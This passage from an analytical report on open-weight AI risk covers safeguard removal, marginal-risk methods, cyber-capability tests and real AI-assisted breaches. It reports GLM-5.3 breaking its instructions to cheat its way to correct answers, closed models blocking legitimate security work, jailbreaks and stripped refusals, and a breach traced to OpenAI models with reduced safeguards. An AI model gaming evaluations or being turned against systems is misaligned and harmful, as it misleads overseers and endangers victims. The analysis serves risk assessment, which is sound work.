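| Repairing a weakness | The repair reaches every user at once | The repair reaches only those who install it |
| Marking AI-made content | The service can add a watermark | Users can leave the watermark out |
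| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Existing copies remain |

AISI describes most of these losses as permanent. Refusal training, by contrast, is part of the weights and comes with every copy, but undoing it takes far less skill and computing power than training the model did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download and run.

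Some open-weight models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Its refusals seem to have depended on whether a request openly stated a bad purpose.

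A closed developer keeps its advantage only while its weights stay secret. Anyone who stole them would have a stronger model than any open one, without the developer's controls. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they doubt that current security would stop the most sophisticated attackers.

### What still limits a downloaded model

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running these models takes expensive hardware and considerable expertise. But this barrier applies mainly to people who want to run a model privately, since anyone else can rent access. At the developers' list prices in July 2026, AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same number of tokens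 cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

When people run an open-weight model on rented computers, there is again a company that could notice misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places to run such a model: the user's own computer, a general cloud service, and a specialised hosting provider. The specialised provider knows which model each customer is using, so the model's developer could arrange some monitoring with it. But one strict provider would achieve little when 50 providers sell access to the same DeepSeek model.

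Download sites can also remove models that people have altered for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual users but not motivated ones, who can find copies elsewhere. The French developer Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner who could remove the model. Restrictions on an original model also often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

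NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on open weights that legal takedown requests are more likely to work against large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. A small model on a laptop is much harder to police. The most capable open-weight models may therefore be somewhat easier to control than weaker ones, at least until ordinary computers can run them.

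### Marginal risk

How much this loss of control matters depends on what people could do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for finding out:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
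6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

NTIA used the same idea but set a stricter test. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made it greater than closed models did, if it exceeded the risk from other technology, such as search engines or less capable AI, and if future open models would add to the risk from those already published. NTIA conceded that these conditions were difficult to assess, because researchers mostly study models after their release.

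Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps for assessing added risk and found that only one completed them all. The four studies on targeted scam emails, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of added risk. The review shows that much of the early argument about open weights took the added risk for granted. It doesn't show that the risk was low, and it dates from February 2024, when models were far weaker.

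#### An example: faked sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for sexual images that people fake of others without their consent.

**The threat.** Individuals and online groups make such images of people they know and of public figures, sometimes for blackmail.

People had made sexualised images with Photoshop for years, and later with simple face-swapping tools. Before the current open image models existed, users of a single Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 such images of women.

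Little could be done about the software, which was already widespread and ran on ordinary computers. Defences against sharing the images were better. For example, the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known images across platforms.

People adapted open image models to depict specific individuals, and others could then use the adapted models without any technical skill, which was much easier than using Photoshop. Developers of closed models could enforce rules against such images, but users of open models could easily bypass them. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.

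**Ease of defending.** Many of the models can run on a phone or laptop, so restricting access to them is not realistic. Platforms and police can still act against versions built for this purpose and against image sharing, though encrypted and anonymous channels make this harder.

**Uncertainty.** Better safeguards on future models would not affect the ones people already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. The closed models had safeguards, and the older tools took more skill. This is a problem for the safety claim, which assumes that people who intend harm can already get comparable help from closed models or other tools. The open models were good enough for the purpose, whether or not they were behind the frontier.

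In the same analysis, Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the added risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The hacking advances of 2026 make the second assumption doubtful. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore go out of date even if the model it covers never changes.

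### Harms that need little capability

Child sexual abuse imagery is the best-counted harm of this kind. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for such material online, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). Videos rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the charity's page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. In October 2026, the charity reported finding more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025.

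The charity notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which probably explains part of the rise in videos. But its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If both 2025 figures use the same definitions, the number of still images it counted fell from about 7,000 to 4,600 while videos rose sharply, but that doesn't show that people made fewer images. Fakes also harm people beyond their own victims, because police who have to sort through them may have less time to find real children in danger.

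Fraud and influence campaigns are harder to count, partly because people can rarely tell which model wrote a message. Tse and colleagues write that people can run open-weight models without the watermarks a closed service might add, which makes AI-written propaganda and scam messages harder to trace.

The added risk from open weights may be small for ordinary scam emails, because spam filters can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. Scammers also need working accounts, contact details and a way to collect the money, which a better model doesn't provide. The added risk may also be small for much political propaganda. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, but a campaign still has to reach an audience.

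### Misuse of closed models

Criminals use closed models even though providers control access to them. Bengio and colleagues cite security reports in which AI companies describe criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools to help with cyber operations. They find that developers have made safeguards harder to bypass, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some inputs, called universal jailbreaks, defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. The research group FAR.AI discovered hundreds of them when it tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, according to The Next Web. The developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses, but only after learning about them.

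The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation suggest that bans have limits too. Some developers of closed models also let customers train a model further on the developer's servers, and NTIA notes that this can weaken refusals there as well.

We can't tell from these cases whether criminals prefer closed or open-weight models. A closed developer can search its traffic for abuse and publish what it finds, but misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record for anyone else to examine. A long list of closed-model cases is therefore partly a result of effective monitoring.

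A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of what its models do, even when no criminal customer is involved. OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test.

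Even so, controls that sometimes fail still slow attackers down, cost them money, may expose them, and can cut them off halfway through an operation. SaferAI's unfinished test of Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that such controls stop many people who don't know how to get round them. An open release probably helps these people most. It gives less help to a state-backed group that can already get past a closed model's safeguards, although such a group may still value a model it can use without being monitored.

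### When each release becomes the next baseline

Assessing each model's marginal risk separately can miss harm that accumulates over many releases. Suppose AI misuse does 100 units of harm a year, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5. If every new open-weight model adds 4, each one passes, but after 25 releases the annual harm has doubled.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last a slippery slope. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, compares it to slowly boiling a frog. NTIA's third condition has this problem because it counts only what a future model adds to those already published, though NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another.

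The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* goes further and rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. A calculation shows why someone might think so. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first two together create a 96% chance of at least one catastrophe, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. Measured by marginal risk, the third developer looks fairly harmless, even though its model is as dangerous as the other two.

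An open release could also increase the misuse of closed models, because competition gives their developers a reason to weaken their safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies, found that some closed developers allow themselves weaker safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rival's release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk, but promises to remain more protective than the rival. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that competition could go further, with every company behaving recklessly because it expects the others to.

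#### Fixed baselines and cumulative limits

One remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. In the example above, a limit of 20 units above the original 100 would allow five releases and block the sixth.

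But a fixed limit works well only if every developer has to follow it. Suppose another developer publishes the sixth model anyway, which brings the harm to 124. A seventh model that added no harm would then break the limit too, even though blocking it would prevent none. A regulator would need both baselines, because the moving one is better for judging that single model and the fixed one is better for judging whether a series of releases has gone too far.

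Whether the baseline is a closed or an open model also matters, because access to a closed model can be withdrawn. SC Media reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable because of Mythos' hacking ability. A developer that had justified publishing weights by pointing to Fable's availability would have lost that justification, but the published copies would still have been available.

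Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of successive releases requires a stricter threshold. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control what happens after release. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how much harm society can absorb. This is a fair reply to the boiling-frog argument, since harm need not keep rising if defences improve quickly enough between releases.

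They also recommend, less convincingly, the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. Because the frontier keeps moving, a model with the same abilities could need full testing one year and only lighter checks the next, without being any safer. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, also benefits from lighter rules for models behind the frontier, though the stricter danger threshold goes against its interests.

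### Benefits for defenders and researchers

Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2 because closed models' filters could not distinguish them from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that AI analysis did in hours what usually takes days. Staff ran the model privately, so the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen passwords and keys outside the company. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier but good enough for this job.

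Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, described the same problem to SC Media, and still uses an older closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, because newer ones increasingly block legitimate work. Developers of closed models could help by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but that would not help an organisation that has to keep its data on its own machines.

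People disagree about how far the Hugging Face case generalises. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the stronger argument. GLM-5.2 helped investigators understand an attack that had already happened. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

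Private hosting is also useful outside security. Hospitals and banks can use a model without sending patient or customer records to its developer. AISI adds that an open-weight model gives users something dependable to build on, because its provider can't change or retire it. People can also adapt it to languages and specialist work that large developers neglect.

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its parameters and the activity inside it, which an ordinary API doesn't show. Others need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate online behavior, including abuse. Scientists can also use a saved copy to repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire the models that earlier studies used.

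To trace a bias to its source, or to check whether test questions leaked into training, researchers need the training data as well as the weights, and most open-weight developers keep that data private. The research benefits of open weights don't always require a full release, because developers could share the weights only with vetted researchers. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. Kapoor and colleagues' six steps can't settle that trade-off for stronger models, because they measure only the risk of releasing a model and leave out what society loses if it stays closed.

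## Cyberattack capability: what tests and incidents show

Britain's AISI measures models' hacking ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The cyber ranges are simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on both.

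AISI chose 70 narrow tasks that allowed comparisons with older models. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while 8 require a specialist with at least ten years in the field. The other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

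The simulated network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it was new.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, with the lower figure from the narrow tasks and the higher one from the network. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. The result is also hard to interpret, because a model that stalls on step 11 may lack hacking skill or may only be bad at following a long plan. If planning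 is the problem, general progress on long tasks would make open-weight models better at hacking even if nobody trained them to hack.

The open-weight models were also cheaper, both for full runs on the network and for individual tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' list prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the true costs may differ. All of these prices are trivial for a single task, but the difference matters to an attacker who wants to try 10,000, which would cost $2,800 on V4 Pro and $125,000 on Opus 4.5.

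Lyptus Research found a similar lag with a different method, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus rated 291 hacking tasks by how long people take to complete them, and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months.

### Kimi K3 and exploit building

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together before the release. Their assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards full control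 of the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 cases, while the American models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

This gap was much larger than the estimate of four to seven months might suggest, but it was measured in points rather than time. The institutes did not name the American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so outsiders cannot convert the scores into a lag. The institutes also called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone.

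Kimi K3's average includes one attempt out of ten that completed the whole of The Last Ones, so the other nine averaged only about step 15. Even one success in ten matters to an attacker who faces no penalty for failing and can try again. Four public closed models had already completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports six out of ten for a version of Mythos Preview in May.

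The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than a score of 76.2% implies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The models therefore differed less in how much they would have helped a criminal than in ability, and Kimi K3 might have helped more.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak exploit scores. This is plausible because if a closed model blocks requests for exploits, a model trained on its outputs sees few examples of them. But developers can also train the skill directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. In August, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3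 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models it compared. If those figures are right, much of July's gap came from what developers had chosen to train, and one of them narrowed it within weeks.

### GLM-5.3 in the autumn

Epoch AI keeps a separate capability index for hacking, which works like the general index but combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

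This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in open weights. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so by that count the index places GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. Both findings can still be right, because Fasano and colleagues judged whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, while the index averages over many skills. A model may become able to do one dangerous task well before its average score catches up.

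A test that checks only final answers can also overstate a model's skill, because the model may reach them by cheating. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. But in separate evaluations it broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Such shortcuts could still help an attacker if they also work outside the test.

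#### The Firefox test

Cheating is less of a worry when the target is real software. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions tested, the fastest in 12 hours. Such an attack could also steal saved passwords from some of Firefox's 200 million users.

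The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A lone criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that work, while a group that attacked every new version could spread the cost across versions. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second flaw that Mozilla did not know about. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

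The unsuccessful attempts on Google's Chrome cost about another $100,000. The researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. No provider refused their requests or flagged their activity. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, but otherwise it looked just like a real attack.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes and eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. These results aren't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model. Anthropic counted successes per fix, whereas GLM-5.3's test counted successes per Firefox version, and a version counted as broken if any of its fixes led to an attack. Anthropic's exploits also had to run the attacker's code, whereas the goal in GLM-5.3's test was to read a file.

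### The networks of December

On 8 December 2026, AISI published tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with better defences than the earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same tools without internet access, and that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot AI sold it.

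| Network | Main difficulties | Complete attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complete attacks by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus software on every machine, stricter login rules | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside the network, and machines have current patches | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route for an attack, and reviewers knew of none | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

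On the first network, Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 20 of the 23 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 19. On the second, Mythos 5 reached step 21 at best. AISI calls the two models comparable, and ten attempts are too few to support a stronger conclusion. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from about 3% to 56%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of a successful attack at about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend an average of about $140 per successful break-in on the first network and $420 on the second.

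Moonshot AI had said that it removed hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still not far behind June's closed models at attacking networks. AISI did not test exploit building, where Kimi K3 had been weakest and where the missing data might have a clearer effect.

Both models failed to compromise the hardest network, Zero Energy, while the newest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. AISI published the OpenAI results separately, about a week earlier, and the test conditions may not have been identical. Twelve failures also don't rule out a low success rate, since a model that succeeded one time in five would still fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Even so, the difference between the open and closed models' results is far too large to be due to chance.

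### How the lag can hold while the danger rises

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | Several | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
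| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |

The 2026 estimates all fall between four and seven months and show no clear trend. They come from different tests, so the drop from nearly seven months to 4.5 on AISI's networks is not good evidence that open-weight models are catching up.

The last figure also depends on which closed model is the starting point. It measures the time from Mythos 5's release in June to when Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, and Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview in early April, almost seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.

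Over the same period, the attacks that anyone could run with downloaded weights became much more serious. In June 2026, the best open-weight model typically stalled a third of the way through an attack on a poorly defended network. In November, an open-weight model sometimes took over a network with antivirus software on every machine. If the lag is constant, open-weight models repeat the frontier's progress a few months later, so they advance quickly when the frontier does.

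According to Lyptus Research, the length of hacking tasks that the best AI models could handle, measured by how long the tasks take a human, grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026. Since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. Open-weight models lag closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. If the doubling rate and the lag both held for a year, the best open-weight model could handle tasks more than four times as long as before, though still about half as long as the best closed model could.

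Progress has also come in jumps, which open-weight models make after the same delay. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend when it appeared.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview within five months. Test results support the claim that the lag is no longer safe more strongly than the claim that it is shorter than six months. Testers' estimates of the lag still include six months, but a model that far behind can now do things that no public model could do a year ago.

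Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by the first half of September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between about January and April 2027. This guess assumes that open-weight developers can keep their pace despite the new limits on chips and distillation, which is far from certain.

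### What simulated networks leave out

AISI's test networks have no security staff and no software that responds to an intrusion, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life contain a route to the goal that was built in on purpose, so a model that keeps looking will find one. The December networks also had no cloud services, which most real companies use. AISI therefore says that success on these networks does not show that a model could break into a well-defended organisation.

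Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. In July, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, but an attacker might. Small token budgets also lower results. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Someone with a valuable target can pay for the larger budget and step in when the model gets stuck.

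Real attackers can also try many targets, while a test measures success against one. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking into each of 200 well-defended organisations, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 87% chance of breaking into at least one. A government responsible for all 200 would therefore face a much larger risk than any single organisation.

Sceptics said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair reason to doubt that a high benchmark score leads directly to disaster, but it is poor evidence about an equally capable model without GPT-5.5's controls. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its developer can refuse requests and ban accounts.

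### Attacks with open-weight models

In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into several South Korean banks and other financial firms. The House committees call the episode an early warning and, citing public reports, attribute it to a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool, ARTEX, is open-source software that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. Some parts of this account are much better established than others.

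The thefts are well established because the banks reported them. Shinhan Bank said the theft affected about 25,000 customers and exposed data including names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. Lee counts at least five affected lenders in total, while Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, gives at least seven institutions and 68,000 people.

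The evidence that AI did much of the work is fairly good. South Korea's president said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. The American security firm CrowdStrike found computers that the attacker had used and described them in its report *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike is the only source for which models the attacker used. It concluded that the attacker mainly ran ARTEX on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

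Nobody has identified the attacker. CrowdStrike thinks it was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It found a draft résumé that pointed to a person in Guangdong, but the details contradicted one another and the firm could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). Police have not ruled out an organised group.

If CrowdStrike is right about the models, the attacker had access to GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best hacking test results at the time, but did most of the work with the cheaper V4.1 Flash. A weaker model was apparently enough for this attacker, as it is for many paying customers. But the breaches don't show how much harm open weights added. The attacker may have paid to use V4.1 Flash through an API, in which case a closed model with equally loose controls would have worked just as well. The banks' defences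 may also have been poor enough for older tools to succeed. The head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

Bank deposits also fell after the breaches. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that customers' demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Deposits move for other reasons too, so the breaches may not account for the whole drop.

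Later in October, CrowdStrike found ARTEX and a DeepSeek model in an espionage campaign that it attributes to Vapor Panda, its name for a group with links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) adds that the group used another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and that a single control server attacked organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike says the group got deep into two Latin American foreign ministries, probably broke into a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East.

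The server sometimes exposed its own files, so CrowdStrike could recover records of what the agents had done. Those records are strong evidence about the tools. The link to Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's judgement, and no government or victim has publicly confirmed it. Most of the 200 organisations were targets rather than known victims. A group with state links might have managed a similar campaign without AI, though it would probably have needed more people or more time.

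#### Criminals' interest in GLM-5.2

Criminals appeared to want such models months before these attacks. A week after GLM-5.2 came out in June, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). An analyst at another firm, Halcyon, said criminals who had been buying specialised AI tools or stolen access to closed models could now build their own tools.

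Forum posts show interest, which is much weaker evidence than a break-in. In June, the GuidePoint consultant also said that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in use was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. ARTEX may have changed that since, because a ready-made tool supplies some of the missing skill.

### How far defenders used their lead time

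Anthropic's Project Glasswing was worth more than $100 million, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Mozilla made better use of early access to Mythos Preview than most defenders who had it. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

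Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to access to a strong model and to Mozilla's own improvements in steering the models and filtering out false reports. Smaller projects with the same access but fewer engineers would probably have achieved less, which fits the slow repairs elsewhere in open-source software.

Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. Five months later, GLM-5.3 could break into each new version of Firefox. The spring's work still had value, because the attacks all started from fixes that had not yet reached users. They exposed a weakness in delivering fixes more than in finding bugs. But the latest attacks also needed a flaw that months of searching with a frontier model had missed.

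Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so a fix can still be public for up to seven days before users receive it. GLM-5.3 needed only about half a day for its fastest attack. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, but this is hard for open-source projects, which normally work in public.

Software that received less attention is worse off. In *a year to fix security*, jyn praises Glasswing and Daybreak but argues that they left far too much unrepaired. Anyone with some savings can afford to run GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, and leave it attacking targets day and night. jyn may understate the human involvement this takes, since people were behind both ARTEX campaigns. But the cost argument is sound, and it applies most to small organisations that skilled attackers would previously have ignored.

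In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, which interrupted access for defenders outside the United States during the months when it was most useful.

South Korea's banks show how lead time can pass without much effect. The country's rules require financial firms to separate their internal networks from outside ones, which limits their use of external AI services to look for weaknesses. Officials began discussing an exception for security work in June 2026 and were still considering it on 8 October, the week after the breaches.

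## Biological misuse and safeguards built into the weights

Mozilla can send a fix to every Firefox user within about a week, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, yet Western regulators first authorised one almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most people took much longer. With open-weight models two to eight months behind the frontier, a dangerous ability could reach them before a vaccine developed at that speed was ready. Defenders don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose, so they can't start on the vaccine early and have to rely on measures that work against many pathogens.

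A single successful attempt to start a pandemic could also be catastrophic, whereas a bank that stops 99 out of 100 frauds keeps its losses small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to start a pandemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. Help that tripled each person's chances would raise it to about 3%, although more than 99.99% of attempts would still fail.

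Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas anyone can copy malicious software at no cost. A model that can provide extensive information about biological viruses removes only some of the obstacles to making such a weapon.

### What open-weight models know

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on four biology tests. The tests come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. They cover laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting but leave out the most hazardous material.

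| Test | Questions | Expert score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
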